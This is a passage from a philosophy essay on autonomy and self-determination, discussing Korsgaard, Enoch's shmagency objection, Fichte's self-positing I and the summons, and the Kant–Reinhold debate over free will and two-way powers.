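This account needs laws whose authority doesn't depend on anyone's will, and O'Shea only sketches how there could be any. It also has the odd consequence that whether someone governs himself depends on whether he is right about ethics. Suppose a third salesman has thought just as hard and decided that loyalty to his firm matters more than honesty. He understands his code, feels at home with it and lives by it. If the code has no real authority, he can't have grasped the reasons for its authority, so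 he hasn't made a law his own in O'Shea's sense, though he can't tell this from the inside. Kant might have welcomed this consequence, but coherentists about autonomy, who ask only whether an agent's motives fit its own point of view, would not.

Hegelian philosophers, including Pinkard and Robert Pippin, look for the source of authority in social life and its history. They think people achieve autonomy together by holding one another to norms. Khurana argues that the paradox is fatal only if we think of autonomy as passing a law, and he suggests thinking of it as taking part in a practice. For example, a child learning to speak doesn't choose the grammar of her language. Other people correct her until she gets it right. Yet grammar isn't imposed on her the way an occupying army imposes a curfew, because it exists only in how people like her speak. Later she corrects others and coins words,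 and over the centuries speakers change the grammar itself.

On this model, nobody has to perform a first act of legislation, so nobody needs a prior reason for it, and no single speaker can repeal the rules. But a girl who grows up where women may not own property can master the local practice and scold other women for breaking it, and this skill doesn't make her free. We need a standard for telling which practices make their participants free, and if that standard belongs to another practice, we can ask whether that practice makes its participants free.

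Tiisala, in a doctoral dissertation, goes further and argues that autonomy presupposes heteronomy, or subjection to norms that aren't one's own. He relies on a regress of rules. If applying a rule always required a second rule for how to apply it, no one could apply any rule. At some point people must simply go on as their community does, following norms they have never endorsed. Khurana doesn't claim to remove every difficulty either. He thinks freedom and law depend on each other but remain in tension. But an unchosen start may matter less than it seems, as with the child who learned to share her toys.

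### Agents that make themselves

All of these accounts assume there is already someone to give, find or adopt a law. Korsgaard instead thinks people become agents by acting on principles. O'Shea explains Korsgaard's reasoning as follows. Suppose a woman wants both to finish her work and to go to a friend's party. Because she is aware of both desires, she can ask whether either gives her a reason to act, and neither will simply move her as an instinct would. To act as one person rather than a collection of competing impulses, she needs a principle for deciding. The principle can't just come from outside, because she would need a reason to accept it. By acting on a principle of her own, she makes herself into a single agent.

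This lets Korsgaard explain why anyone should legislate. We have to act, and we can't act without principles. She also argues that we take our reasons from our identities, such as being someone's brother or being a vegetarian, and that we can't give up all of them without losing every reason to act. In valuing these identities, we value ourselves as beings who need reasons, and Korsgaard thinks this commits us to morality.

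O'Shea replies that this doesn't tell us *which* identities to have. A violinist deciding whether to give up music and become a nurse may morally do either, and Korsgaard's theory gives her little further guidance except to be consistent. O'Shea agrees that wanting to read one novel rather than another on a train is reason enough to read it. But when people evaluate their whole character, he thinks they need reasons that don't depend on what they already care about, because upbringing and circumstances produced much of that.

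A more basic objection is that an agent seemingly must exist before it can make itself. If the woman is already an agent, she doesn't need to constitute herself, and if she isn't, there is nobody to adopt a principle. Fichte faced a version of this problem in the 1790s. Korsgaard raises it herself in *Self-Constitution* (2009) and answers by pointing to living things, which maintain themselves by their own activity. A tree grows leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. Being a living tree consists in keeping this activity going, so no finished tree has to exist before the activity begins. Korsgaard thinks that being an agent similarly consists in continually making oneself into one.

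In *Life and Autonomy*, Khurana develops the comparison between organisms and autonomous agents. When a migratory bird flies north in spring, the season prompts it to go, but only because of the kind of bird it is. The same conditions have no such effect on a lump of matter of the same weight. In this sense, the bird follows its own law. But a computer that switches itself off when its battery runs low also follows its inner nature, and we wouldn't call it autonomous, so having an inner nature isn't enough. Khurana draws on Kant's account of organisms to explain the difference. The parts of both machines and organisms fit together into a working whole, but a machine's parts fit because someone designed it, whereas an organism organises itself.

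This is a good reply to the charge that self-constitution is impossible. The circle is benign because it extends over time. This year's leaves feed the tree that will grow next year's, and the tree never creates itself out of nothing. A person can likewise keep herself together today by acting on principles she formed last year. But every tree starts from a seed that another tree produced, and a person's first principles also come from elsewhere. The tree, like the bacterium, also maintains itself without giving itself any principle it could have rejected. According to Khurana, Kant seems to have thought that we have to abstract from our living nature to be free.

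The comparison also doesn't show that an agent's principle must be moral. A gangster might unify his life around a strict code of loyalty. Korsgaard believes only the Moral Law can fully unify an agent, but this requires a further argument about how much unity an agent needs.

### Why be an agent at all?

Korsgaard's approach is a form of *constitutivism*, which tries to derive the norms of reason and morality from what it takes to be an agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argues that such theories can't explain why those norms bind anyone. Suppose we tell someone that agents necessarily aim to constitute themselves. He replies that he doesn't care about being an agent and is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks this aim.

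Enoch uses the rules of chess to show what is wrong with constitutivism. Someone who keeps moving her rook diagonally isn't playing chess, but this gives her no reason to stop unless she has a reason to play chess. Likewise, Enoch thinks, the rules of agency bind us only if we have a reason to be agents. Constitutivists can't assume that reason, because they set out to explain where such reasons come from.

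Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that a chess player can stop playing to ask whether the game is worth her time, but she can't stop being an agent to ask whether agency is worth it, because weighing reasons is something agents do. Anyone who plays chess or practises law, or is deciding whether to give them up, is also exercising agency. If the shmagent is really arguing with us and asking for reasons, he is already an agent, so he isn't challenging agency from the outside.

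Ferrero's view allows that people can stop being agents. They do so when they fall asleep or die, and some end their lives deliberately. But a person considering suicide is still weighing reasons, and if she decides on it, she still has to choose suitable means. She isn't indifferent to the standards of agency, because she uses them to decide whether to remain an agent.

If this is right, Enoch's shmagent can't coherently put his question to us. There could still be creatures that never ask for reasons, but they would raise no objection that we had to answer. We may doubt, though, that being unable to leave a game gives us a reason to play it well. If someone couldn't stop playing chess, it wouldn't follow that she had a reason to checkmate her opponent. Constitutivists can say that she understands this only because she can judge the game by the standards of agency, and that we have no wider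 standards for judging agency. But this shows only that we can't criticise agency without using it, and Ferrero accepts that agency might still fail by its own standards. Kant's argument that we have to regard ourselves as free had a similar gap.

Another reply to Enoch is that we don't need a reason to be agents. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. Silverstein also denies that the authority of agency's basic norm depends on whether agency can validate itself. Similarly, a man who became a father by accident may have had no reason to become one, but he has a reason to feed his child. But we can explain his reason by the child's needs, which matter whether or not he cares about being a father. Constitutivists can't appeal to anything like this, because on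 their view all such reasons come from agency itself.

They can still insist that a standard has authority over an agent if the agent has to use it to assess anything. But the program with goals A, B and C would be in that position if R were the only rule it could use to assess rules. As with the rules that selected themselves, this would give it no reason to have R rather than another rule.

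## Fichte's account of a self that posits itself

Korsgaard's tree keeps itself alive, but it grew from another tree's seed. Johann Gottlieb Fichte wanted an account of a self that doesn't need anything else to produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Gottlieb Fichte*, he took up a chair at the University of Jena in May 1794 and laid the foundations of his system during the next six years. The system starts from what he called "the I", meaning whatever is conscious of itself when someone thinks "I". Fichte held that the I is nothing apart from its own activity, so nothing has to exist first to start that activity.

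### The circle of reflection

Fichte came to this view because he saw a fault in the most obvious explanation of self-consciousness. On that explanation, a person first perceives and thinks, and then becomes conscious of herself by making herself the object of her attention. The German philosopher Dieter Henrich, who reconstructed Fichte's criticism in a 1966 essay, called this explanation the reflection theory.

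Dews (2025), in *Commemorating Dieter Henrich*, illustrates the fault with a shop's security monitor. Suppose a customer glances at the screen and sees someone in a red coat scratching his ear. He can work out from this that he is looking at himself only if he already knows that *he* is wearing a red coat and scratching his ear. The monitor might show him what he looks like from behind, but it can't be how he first became aware of himself.

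Looking inward doesn't help, because if the customer notices a thought about lunch, he still has to know that he is the one having it. Sá Pereira (2021), in *Fichte's Original Insight Reviewed*, presents this as a dilemma. If the customer learns it by a further act of reflection, the same question arises about that act, and so on forever. If he knew it before he looked, then reflection relied on the self-knowledge it was supposed to explain. People do reflect on themselves, but the dilemma shows that they can't have become self-conscious that way.

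Henrich also pointed out that we can find an I through reflection only if it already exists. This matters for self-determination because, if an agent became conscious of herself by discovering a self, that self would already have a character she had no part in giving it.

### The I as its own act

In his *System of Ethics* (1798), which A. E. Kroeger translated as *The Science of Ethics as Based on the Science of Knowledge* (1907), Fichte asks you to think of a wall and then of yourself. You take your thinking and the wall to be different things, but when you think of yourself, your thinking and what you are thinking of are the same. Fichte believes this is all "I" means, so you never have to pick yourself out from several candidates.

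Wood, in *Fichte's Philosophy of Right and Ethics*, gives a reason to think that people can be conscious of themselves without stopping to think about themselves. A woman absorbed in a novel is paying attention to the characters, but if someone asks what she is doing, she can answer at once that she is reading and has been for some time. She can say this without first observing herself because she was aware all along of her reading as something she was doing.

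Fichte therefore rejects the idea that a self exists first and then comes to know itself. His formula is that "the I posits itself absolutely", where to posit something is roughly to put it forward as being so. When the I posits itself, the agent, the act and the product are one thing, whereas a carpenter, the work of making a table and the table are three. So for Fichte, my existence doesn't explain my thinking of myself, or the other way around, because they aren't two things.

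Sá Pereira quotes a critic, Ulrich Pothast, who asked how anyone could perform the act of self-positing without already existing. This assumes that whatever acts must exist before it acts, which is true of a carpenter but not of a storm, because a storm consists of activities like blowing. If the I is an activity, it doesn't have to exist before it acts either.

But storms have causes, and something else could likewise start the activity of an I, even if the I is nothing but that activity. The wearing off of an anaesthetic seems to do this whenever a patient wakes up. So the I could be its own ground in the constitutive sense but not in the causal sense. Fichte would reject the example. He thinks that we can speak of objects, including drugs and brains, only as objects for some consciousness, so they can't produce consciousness in the first place. This argument isn't enough to persuade anyone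 who believes that brains existed before there were theories about them.

Henrich objected that Fichte had described the circle without getting out of it. On the bare formula, the I brings itself about, but a thing could do that without knowing it, as a bacterium does. In the later 1790s Fichte wrote that the I posits itself *as* positing itself. This adds the missing knowledge, but now the I has to know that the activity is its own, and the customer at the monitor couldn't know anything like that without already being aware of himself. Later still, Fichte called the I an activity with an eye implanted in it. Dews calls this a metaphor that doesn't even outline a solution. On Henrich's reading, the metaphor also suggests that the I has a ground it can't explain from its own standpoint, and after leaving Jena, Fichte came to treat the knowing self as a manifestation of something more basic,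 which he called "being" or "life".

After several years of looking for a better theory, Henrich concluded in the 1970s that every explanation of self-consciousness is circular and that we have to accept self-consciousness as basic. This would mean that an agent starts with self-consciousness and can't account for it. Schick (2021) disagrees in *From Being Reflexive to Absolute Reflection*, defending Fichte's I as a modified version of the reflection theory. Ernst Tugendhat instead thought that the puzzle rests on a mistake, because a person who says "I'm in pain" isn't identifying any object as herself. If he is right, there is no circularity to avoid, but we also lose Fichte's main reason for believing in self-positing.

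### From willing to a law

In the *System of Ethics* Fichte uses this account of the I to explain morality. He begins with people's feeling that they must do some things and mustn't do others, whatever they are trying to achieve. Kant's clerk, for example, might feel that he mustn't sign the false report. To find out where this feeling comes from, Fichte asks each reader to think of herself apart from everything that isn't herself.

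Fichte first argues that a rational agent can find herself only as willing. If she just thinks about herself, the thinker and the object are the same, but only because she is doing the thinking. To *find* herself, she has to come across something that is an I whether or not she thinks about it. An I acts on itself, so what she finds must do this on its own. According to Fichte, to really act on oneself, rather than only contemplate oneself, is to determine oneself, and this is what we mean by willing.

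A person always wills something in particular. A baker wills to make bread, for which she needs flour and an oven, and she knows what bread is only from experience. Fichte removes all of this to find what belongs to her alone. He compares her to a steel spring that someone is pressing. The pressure explains why the spring is pushing back now, but not why it tends to push back when pressed. The spring is still elastic after the pressure stops. Similarly, Fichte thinks that if we take away everything the baker wills, she still has a tendency to be active of herself, solely for the sake of that activity.

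This is probably the hardest step to accept. Wood, in *Fichte's Deduction of the Moral Principle*, admits that Fichte's phrases for the tendency are more likely to perplex than to inform. A spring is elastic because of how its atoms hold together, but Fichte can't explain the I's tendency in a similar way because he denies that the I has a fixed make-up. He can only ask readers to carry out the subtraction and see what remains, and some may find nothing.

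A spring pushes back by its own nature, but we don't call it free. Fichte adds that it wouldn't be free even if it sometimes resisted and sometimes gave way for no reason, because that would be chance. He concludes that a free being must exist before it has a nature. A spring can't do this, but an intelligent being can have a concept of what it will become, and the concept can help bring that about. When the baker becomes conscious of her tendency to be active, she brings it under the control of her own thinking rather than merely watching it. As Fichte puts it, she tears herself loose from herself. Wood compares Fichte's view to Jean-Paul Sartre's slogan that existence precedes essence, though Wood doesn't think the I has to exist for a time before it determines itself.

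At this point Fichte declares that the I is its own ground in every respect. Strawson would ask why the baker formed one concept of her future rather than another. Fichte answers that such a concept determines itself. If an object determined it, he says, she wouldn't be absolutely active, which would contradict his presupposition. So the regress stops because he has assumed from the start that it does.

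So far, the baker has only a power to determine herself, which she might never use. But Fichte holds that self-determination is her essence. If her essence made her determine herself, as the spring's nature makes it push back, she wouldn't be free. If it were just a power, she might use it now and then or not at all, and we couldn't call self-determination her essence. Fichte's solution is to move the necessity from what she does to what she thinks. Whenever she thinks of herself as free, she has to think that she *ought* always to determine herself by her own concepts and never let anything external do it for her. This is the law of self-sufficiency, and she can break it.

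Kant held that freedom and the Moral Law imply each other. Fichte says that they are a single thought, which gives him a reply to the Kantian paradox. An agent doesn't need an earlier reason to adopt the law, because she never adopts it as one law among several. She also can't repeal it unless she stops thinking of herself as free.

It is much less clear what the law requires of her. Fichte grants that a free being could adopt selfishness, laziness or the oppression of others as a rule and follow it consistently. He can object that a lazy man lets his desire for comfort determine what he does. This objection is weaker against a tyrant who oppresses people so that he never has to depend on them. Wood agrees that the law has no specific content at this stage, and Fichte tries to supply it later in the book.

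### What the deduction assumes

Most commentators think that Fichte is trying to derive the moral law itself, which Kant had come to regard as a fact of reason that nobody can derive. But Fichte also says, with approval, that Kant bases our conviction of freedom on our consciousness of the moral law. In 1861 Christfried Albert Thilo accused Fichte of arguing in a circle, because he seemed to derive the law from freedom and then freedom from the law.

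Ware (2019), in *Fichte's Deduction of the Moral Law*, defends Fichte by arguing that the usual reading conflates the feeling that we have to do certain things, which everyone knows from ordinary life, with the law that we should determine ourselves by the concept of self-sufficiency, which only philosophers formulate. On Ware's reading, Fichte starts with the feeling and traces it back to the law, so he doesn't assume what he means to establish. He can then use the law to support our belief in freedom, because the law is the only evidence that our power to determine ourselves is more than a bare possibility.

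This fits the opening of the book, where Fichte promises to explain the feeling. He warns readers not to look for an explanation of duty outside our consciousness of it. But Thilo's complaint was about freedom and the law, so distinguishing the feeling from the law doesn't fully answer him. If freedom and the law are one thought, neither can be independent evidence for the other, and a person who doubts one will doubt both. Ware accepts that Fichte isn't trying to justify morality from premises that a moral sceptic would share.

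Fichte says that willing appears to us to have no cause outside itself, but he admits that it might have one we can't comprehend, and that no theoretical argument rules this out. His reason for refusing to explain the appearance away is practical: "I will be independent: hence I resolve to consider myself independent." He calls this resolve faith. He thinks his opponents, who start from things that exist independently of any mind, also rely on faith but usually don't realise it. Later he writes that the claim that a rational being is its own ground can't be proven.

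So the most thorough attempt to describe an agent as its own ground openly presupposes freedom. Unlike someone giving a circular proof, Fichte doesn't claim to have supported this assumption. But a resolve is a strange foundation for this claim. If the baker resolves to consider herself brave, she may become braver, because people who think they are brave sometimes act that way, but resolving to consider her willing uncaused can't make it uncaused. And if outside causes do determine what she wills, they also determined whether she would make the resolve. Fichte could reply that anyone who worries about this has gone back to looking at herself as an object but, as with Kant's presupposition of freedom, that doesn't show that the worry is false.

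### The summons

Fichte thought away everything foreign to isolate what is the agent's own, but he didn't believe that a finite agent could do without anything foreign. In the *System of Ethics* he says that we perceive our own activity only where something resists it. This leads to a second circle, which he had addressed in his 1796 book on natural right. An agent can think of herself as able to bring things about only if she already has an object to act on. But she can have an object only if she is already aware of her own activity, since objects are what limit that activity. If she encountered the object earlier, she must have been aware of her activity then, which would have required a still earlier object.

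Wood explains that, for Fichte, the agent must act on something and come up against it at the same moment. The thing she comes up against must therefore be her own free action, presented to her from outside. Fichte thinks this happens when another agent summons her to act freely.

For example, a father holds out his hand to his small daughter and asks for her spoon. If he closed her fingers around it and moved her arm, she would learn nothing about what she can do. By asking, he presents handing over the spoon as something she can choose to do or not. Whether she hands it over or keeps it, she responds by her own action. Only someone who thinks of her as able to respond can make such a request, which is why Fichte believes that the summons must come from another rational being. He put this briefly as "No thou, no I", and *Foundations of Natural Right According to the Principles of the Wissenschaftslehre*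 states as a theorem that a finite rational being can't ascribe free efficacy to itself without also ascribing it to others.

The summons breaks the second circle, but Henrich's objection to similar theories suggests that it still faces the first one. George Herbert Mead and Jürgen Habermas held that people become self-conscious by communicating with others. Henrich replied, as Dews reports, that I can't take someone's response as directed at me unless I already have some idea of myself. The girl likewise has to understand that her father is asking *her*. Fichte might answer that she needs only the awareness that the woman reading the novel had, and that the summons then explains how she comes to think of herself as someone who can do things. If so, the summons can't explain how there came to be a self at all, and Fichte still needs self-positing to explain that.

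Fichte's account also raises the question of who summoned the first agent. The girl's father learned that he was an agent from his own parents, and they learned it from theirs. Since there haven't always been people, this series must have a beginning, but on Fichte's account nobody could have begun it. The first autonomous act presents the same difficulty.

A god could have summoned the first human agent. Fichte's theorem covers only *finite* rational beings, so an infinite one might not need a summons. But then every human's agency ultimately depends on a being the theorem doesn't cover, and we would need some other reason to believe in that being.

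Or the first summons may not have come from a fully free agent. Perhaps our ancestors at first grabbed food from each other, later held out a hand and waited, and gradually came to treat this gesture as a request. This seems plausible as history, but it means giving up Fichte's claim that only a rational being can issue a summons, because the earliest ones would have come from creatures that didn't yet think of each other as free.

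Fichte's defenders could instead read the theorem as a claim about what an agent has to think, not about who spoke first. The first agent would then only have had to believe that someone was addressing her, and she might have been wrong. If she had mistaken the wind for a voice calling her, she could have come to regard herself as free just as the girl at the table did, without any other agent. The argument would then show that agents must believe in other agents, which is weaker than showing that there are any.

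The gradual story seems the best of these answers, and it makes Fichte's agent much less self-sufficient than the I of his first formula, because someone or something else had to draw her into acting freely. What she does next may still be her own, since a summons, unlike a push, doesn't settle how she responds. But the summons doesn't explain how the girl gets from being able to hand over the spoon or keep it to actually doing one of them. Fichte had already raised this problem in his review of Leonhard Creuzer, and he later described it as the will's passage from indeterminacy to determinacy.

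## Having a power of self-determination and exercising it

When the girl's father asks for the spoon, she can hand it over or keep it, and a moment later she does one or the other. We could call her self-determining because of what she can do or because of what she does, but either reason raises problems.

Suppose an agent is self-determining only while she exercises her power of self-determination. Then before she hands over a spoon, for example, she has no such power with which to do it. Fichte seems to accept this, since his self-positing I is nothing apart from its own activity. But it means that an agent stops being self-determining whenever she falls asleep. We also couldn't say that a man who ignored a fire alarm could have responded to it.

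Suppose instead that having the power of self-determination is enough to make an agent self-determining. A swimmer can still swim while she is lying on the beach, and the girl likewise has her power before and after she uses it. But she didn't give herself the power, since she would already have needed it to do so. This may not matter much, because the music student also did nothing to acquire her ability to judge symphonies. The harder problem is that a power to hand over the spoon or keep it leaves open which she will do. If something outside her settles that, she doesn't determine herself. If nothing settles it, the result looks like chance. And if she settles it by exercising the power, then exercising it, rather than having it, is what makes her self-determining.

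### Whether anyone does wrong freely

In the 1790s, Kant's readers argued about this as a problem of blame. Suppose a clerk gives in to his manager's order and signs a false report. Kant had written in the *Groundwork* that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing. On the reading of Carl Christian Erhard Schmid, a philosopher at Jena, this means that the clerk didn't sign freely. Walsh (2023), in *Fichte’s Account of Free Will in Context*, quotes Schmid's dictionary of Kantian terms, which defines acting freely as acting "in a way that is morally good".

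For Schmid, freedom is reason's power to move us. If reason moves the clerk, he freely refuses to sign. If he signs, obstacles beyond all experience have limited his reason's power. Schmid called this view "intelligible fatalism" because it makes everything a rational being does necessary by the laws of things in themselves, not the laws of appearances. He thought that a power to act in two opposite ways was a contradiction, since it would contain no sufficient reason for either. Johann August Heinrich Ulrich, an older colleague and a critic of Kant, had argued in 1788 that there is no middle way between necessity and chance, and Schmid preferred necessity.

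This gives the clerk a good excuse. If obstacles he knew nothing about stopped his reason from working, he is no more to blame than a runner who missed the race because someone locked her in the changing room. It's also unclear why we should praise a clerk who refuses only because there were no obstacles that day.

Some of Schmid's contemporaries looked for a compromise. *K.L. Reinhold’s Account of Free Will in Relation to Kant’s Religion* (Walsh, 2023) describes one by J. G. K. C. Kiesewetter, who agreed that freedom means following reason's own laws but added that reason itself allows desire to take over. If so, the clerk is to blame after all. But Walsh points out that it is hard to see how something determined by its own laws could freely let other laws determine it.

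Karl Leonhard Reinhold, Fichte's predecessor at Jena, gave up the idea that free action is the activity of reason. In the second volume of his *Letters on the Kantian Philosophy* (1792), he defined free will as a person's capacity to determine himself for or against the Moral Law. Walsh (2020), in *The Fact of Freedom*, explains how this is supposed to work. The clerk has a "selfish drive" that makes him want to keep his income and an "unselfish drive" that presents the demand of the Moral Law. Reinhold calls these two demands "occasioning grounds" because they give the clerk an occasion to act without yet moving him. When he decides, he turns one of them into the "determining ground" on which he acts. The will that does this is separate from both desire and reason, and only its own freedom determines its decision.

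Reinhold argues that people must be able to act against reason freely, because they are responsible for doing so. If only reason's own activity were free, they could not be responsible for it. Schmid could accept that nobody is responsible for acting against reason, but Reinhold finds this absurd, and it would be a serious drawback of Schmid's position.

Reinhold also agrees with Kant that we learn about our freedom from the Moral Law. In his view, a person becomes aware of the law only as a restriction on something he wants, so the clerk can't be aware of his duty without also being aware of his desire. This seems right, but being aware of both doesn't show that he is free to choose between them, because the stronger one might determine what he does.

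### The objection from chance

Salomon Maimon, a philosopher who corresponded with Reinhold, pressed this point by asking why the will follows reason at one moment and the selfish drive at another. If the stronger drive wins, the laws of nature determine what the clerk does, and if it doesn't, chance does. Reinhold was offended. According to Ware, he answered "I let the will depend on itself" and asked whether Maimon couldn't conceive of an absolute cause. Maimon replied that his concept of an absolute cause was exactly the same as his concept of nothing.

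Leonhard Creuzer raised the same objection in a 1793 book. He saw that Reinhold's definition allows for blame, but he thought it ruined morality in another way, because a will that is indifferent between good and evil has no reason to put the Moral Law first.

In his review of Creuzer's book that October, Fichte replied that anyone who asks on what ground freedom chose A rather than not-A has already assumed that free acts need such a ground. Fichte concluded that Creuzer proves there is no freedom only by presupposing that there is none. This is a fair complaint if Creuzer meant to refute someone who denies that the principle of sufficient reason applies to the will. But Fichte also presupposes what is in dispute, because he exempts the will from the principle on the assumption that it is free. Creuzer could reply that the principle holds everywhere else and that Fichte must justify the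 exception.

Fichte also thought that Reinhold had invited the objection by calling the will a cause. If the clerk's act of determining himself is one thing and his being determined to sign is its effect, we will want to know why this cause had this effect. Fichte answered that the act of determining is at the same time the act of becoming determined. He was already treating agent and product as one, though he had not yet published his theory of the I.

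The clerk's hand also moves because of events in his nerves and muscles. Fichte denied that freedom acts on nature or nature on freedom, and suggested that a higher law keeps the two in agreement, like two clocks set to the same time. This avoids making the will another natural cause, but it doesn't make clear how the clerk's freedom could be connected to the ink on the page.

By 1798, in the *System of Ethics*, Fichte described willing as a free transition from indeterminacy to determinacy, of which the agent is conscious. The clerk first considers signing, refusing and asking for a day to think, without intending any of them, and then he intends one. Fichte holds that he can be conscious of determining himself only if he was conscious of being undetermined before. Walsh traces this idea to Reinhold, who had described how a person moves from a passive state to one of self-determination by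 reflecting on what he wants and ought to do. Ware had credited Maimon's criticisms instead, but Walsh finds no evidence that Fichte seriously engaged with Maimon's writing on the will.

The two scholars also disagree about what Fichte thought of Reinhold's definition. Ware thinks that Fichte's review treats the ability to choose for or against the law as belonging only to how our choices appear to us, and adds that Fichte doesn't explain there how immoral choices can be free. Walsh thinks that Fichte accepted the definition and wanted to protect it from Creuzer and Schmid. The *System of Ethics* supports Walsh, at least about the later Fichte, because Fichte says there that Reinhold was quite correct to characterise the will as a capacity to choose.

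Describing a decision as a transition improves on Reinhold's formula by explaining what deciding involves, but it doesn't explain why the clerk's transition ended in signing. Either everything about the clerk was already there while he was undecided, and so was compatible with his refusing, or something new appeared when he decided, and we can ask where that came from.

### Kant's reply

Reinhold had reason to expect Kant's support. In a 1792 essay, which became the first part of *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant wrote that nothing is morally evil except what is our own deed. On this account, the clerk signs because his supreme maxim puts self-love before the Moral Law, and he must have adopted this maxim freely or we couldn't blame him for it.

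Kant's account explains one exercise of freedom by a more basic one, much as Strawson traces principles P1 back to P2. Kant stops there and says that we can't conceive of any ground from which evil first came into us. Reinhold endorsed the account in a review, but Walsh argues that it doesn't fit Reinhold's own theory. In that theory, a person chooses each particular maxim with complete spontaneity, and the choice isn't based on a supreme maxim.

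In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), however, Kant rejected Reinhold's definition. He wrote that freedom of choice can't be defined as the ability to choose for or against the law, even though experience provides many examples of people choosing against it. He held that only freedom in relation to reason's own lawgiving is really a capacity, and "the possibility of deviating from it is an incapacity". He called the rejected definition a "hybrid" because it combines the concept of a capacity with observations of how people exercise it.

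The ability to add illustrates his point. It is an ability to get sums right, and it shouldn't be defined as an ability to get them right or wrong, even though pupils do get sums wrong. A pupil who improved so much that she never made another mistake would be no less able to add. Likewise, Kant's perfectly good will is no less free for never doing wrong.

Reinhold replied the same year in *Some Remarks on the Concept of the Freedom of the Will*. He objects first to the way Kant separates the will, which gives the law, from choice, which acts on it. Kant defines the freedom of choice as the ability of pure reason to be practical, but that sounds like a description of the will. Reinhold also thinks that if freedom rules out immoral action, the Moral Law can no longer prescribe what anyone *ought* to do, and that if deviating from the law were an incapacity, there could be no such law at all.

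The last two objections seem to treat an incapacity as an impossibility. The pupil who gets sums wrong shows that the two are different, since her mistakes are possible. But if she writes that 7 + 5 = 13, she probably believes it, whereas the clerk knows that the report is false. He is more like a pupil who writes 13 to annoy the teacher, and who has to be good at adding to know which answers to avoid. Kant can say that the clerk and this second pupil still fail to let reason govern what they do. But they fail on purpose, and Reinhold's definition was meant to account for that.

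### One power or two

Commentators still disagree about whether Kant changed his mind between 1792 and 1797. Ware thinks he didn't. On his reading, Kant always regarded freedom as a one-way power to begin an action from oneself, which we can exercise only through the Moral Law. We can fail to exercise it properly, just as someone who can walk can stumble, but a possibility isn't always a power. When the clerk signs, he could have refused, but it doesn't follow that when he refuses, he has an equal power to sign.

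Ware uses this to answer Ulrich, who thought that Kant had only moved necessity from nature to a world beyond it. A free will does act with a kind of necessity, but that necessity comes from the will's own law, and Ulrich's argument works only if all necessity comes from something other than the will. On Ware's reading, Kant has much less to say about the clerk who signs. We know that people do wrong and are responsible for it, so the wrong must come from their freedom, but nobody can understand how.

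Ware's opponents think his view gives up too much. Paul Guyer holds that a person always has the capacity to choose against the law as well as for it, and that we can't otherwise make sense of what Kant says about responsibility in the *Religion*. Iain Morrisson relies on student notes from Kant's lectures, in which a man under the pressure of his impulses "can nevertheless act otherwise". Ware replies that the same passage calls a man freer the more his duty compels him, so Kant only means that impulses don't force us to act. Marcus Kohl contrasts a holy will, which does what is right as soon as it recognises it, with a human being, who still has the option of going against her duty when she recognises it. Ware accepts she has this option, as long as we don't call it a power.

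Fix and Pendlebury, in *The Rational Faculty of Desire*, agree that there is no power to do wrong, but try to say more about what wrongdoing is. They argue that there is only one capacity where many readers think Kant believed in two, a will through which we know what is right and a power of choice through which we follow or ignore that knowledge. Kant calls disobeying an *abuse* of choice, which it wouldn't be if choice were a separate capacity equally suited to obeying and disobeying.

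They also put a third thing between a power and its exercise, using a distinction from Aristotle. A baby can learn French, a woman who has learned it knows French even when she is silent, and sometimes she speaks it. In their account, the will is like the baby's capacity, and particular deeds are like speaking. A person's basic orientation, which puts either morality or self-love first, is like knowing French. An orientation towards evil is a corrupted state of the same capacity that an orientation towards good fulfils. They add that evil differs from slipping while walking, because the clerk knows what is right and rejects it, while someone who slips isn't rejecting the standards of good walking.

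The one-way reading fits what Kant wrote in 1797 better than Guyer's does, but a one-way power that sometimes fails leaves the same gap between having the power and exercising it as a power that works both ways. On this reading, reason would explain why the clerk refuses, and only his signing would be inexplicable. Suppose he signed on Monday and refused a similar order on Tuesday. If nothing explains why his reason failed on Monday, nothing explains why it didn't fail again on Tuesday. We can truly say that his reason moved him to refuse, but we still don't know why it did so on Tuesday and not on Monday.

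### Two-way powers today

Philosophers who have no interest in defending Kant also appeal to a *two-way power*, a power to do a thing or to refrain from it in the same circumstances. The idea goes back to Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. Fire can only heat things, and it heats whatever is close enough, but a doctor's knowledge enables her both to cure a patient and to make him ill. Aristotle saw that such a power can't produce both results at once, so something else must determine which one occurs, and he said that this is desire or choice.

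Anthony Kenny revived the distinction in the 1970s. He held that natural powers operate whenever the conditions are right, but a person who can speak French may have every opportunity to do so and still keep quiet. More recently, Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward have argued that agency itself is a two-way power. Steward thinks that whenever agents act, they settle something that was open until then, such as whether an arm will go up. She concludes that there would be no agents if earlier events had already settled everything. She counts many animals as agents too.

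Kim Frost doubts that two-way powers can distinguish agents from other things. We identify a power by what counts as exercising it. If we can describe every exercise of the clerk's power in the same way, for example as deciding whether to sign, then it is a one-way power to decide. If we need two descriptions, signing and refraining, then he has two one-way powers. But plenty of things that aren't agents also have more than one power, such as a thermostat, which can turn the heating on and off.

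Alvarez and Steward might reply that a thermostat turns the heating on at one temperature and off at another, whereas an agent can go either way in the same circumstances. But a radioactive atom can also, in the same circumstances, decay or not decay within the next hour, and we don't think the atom settles which happens. We surely want to add that the agent *controls* which way things go, but the two-way power was supposed to help us understand what such control is.

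The old objection from chance also arises here. Suppose the clerk refuses because he cares about honesty, but could have signed in exactly the same circumstances because he wanted to keep his job. He would have cared just as much about honesty if he had signed, so his caring about it doesn't seem to explain why he refused *rather than* signed.

One answer is that an explanation doesn't have to rule out the alternative. Smoking can explain why a man got lung cancer even though many people who smoke just as much never get it. Similarly, the clerk's honesty can explain his refusal even if he could have done otherwise. This is a good reply to the claim that an undetermined act can't have an explanation, but it doesn't show that the clerk was in control, because the smoker didn't control whether he was one of the smokers who got cancer.

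Peter van Inwagen illustrates the problem by imagining that God keeps returning the universe to the moment just before a choice. Suppose that in a thousand replays the clerk refuses about seven hundred times and signs in the rest. He is exactly the same before the choice in every replay. It then seems that he has a 70% chance of refusing, and that what he does in any one replay is a matter of luck.

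Steward could say that the clerk settles the matter every time and that the numbers only show how often he settles it each way. The numbers are compatible with this, but they would also be compatible with a random process in his brain, so we can't tell from the pattern of results whether he has the power. If there is a difference, it lies in the exercise of the power, and we can say only that the clerk exercised it. Fichte said something very similar when he called self-determination a single, simple act.

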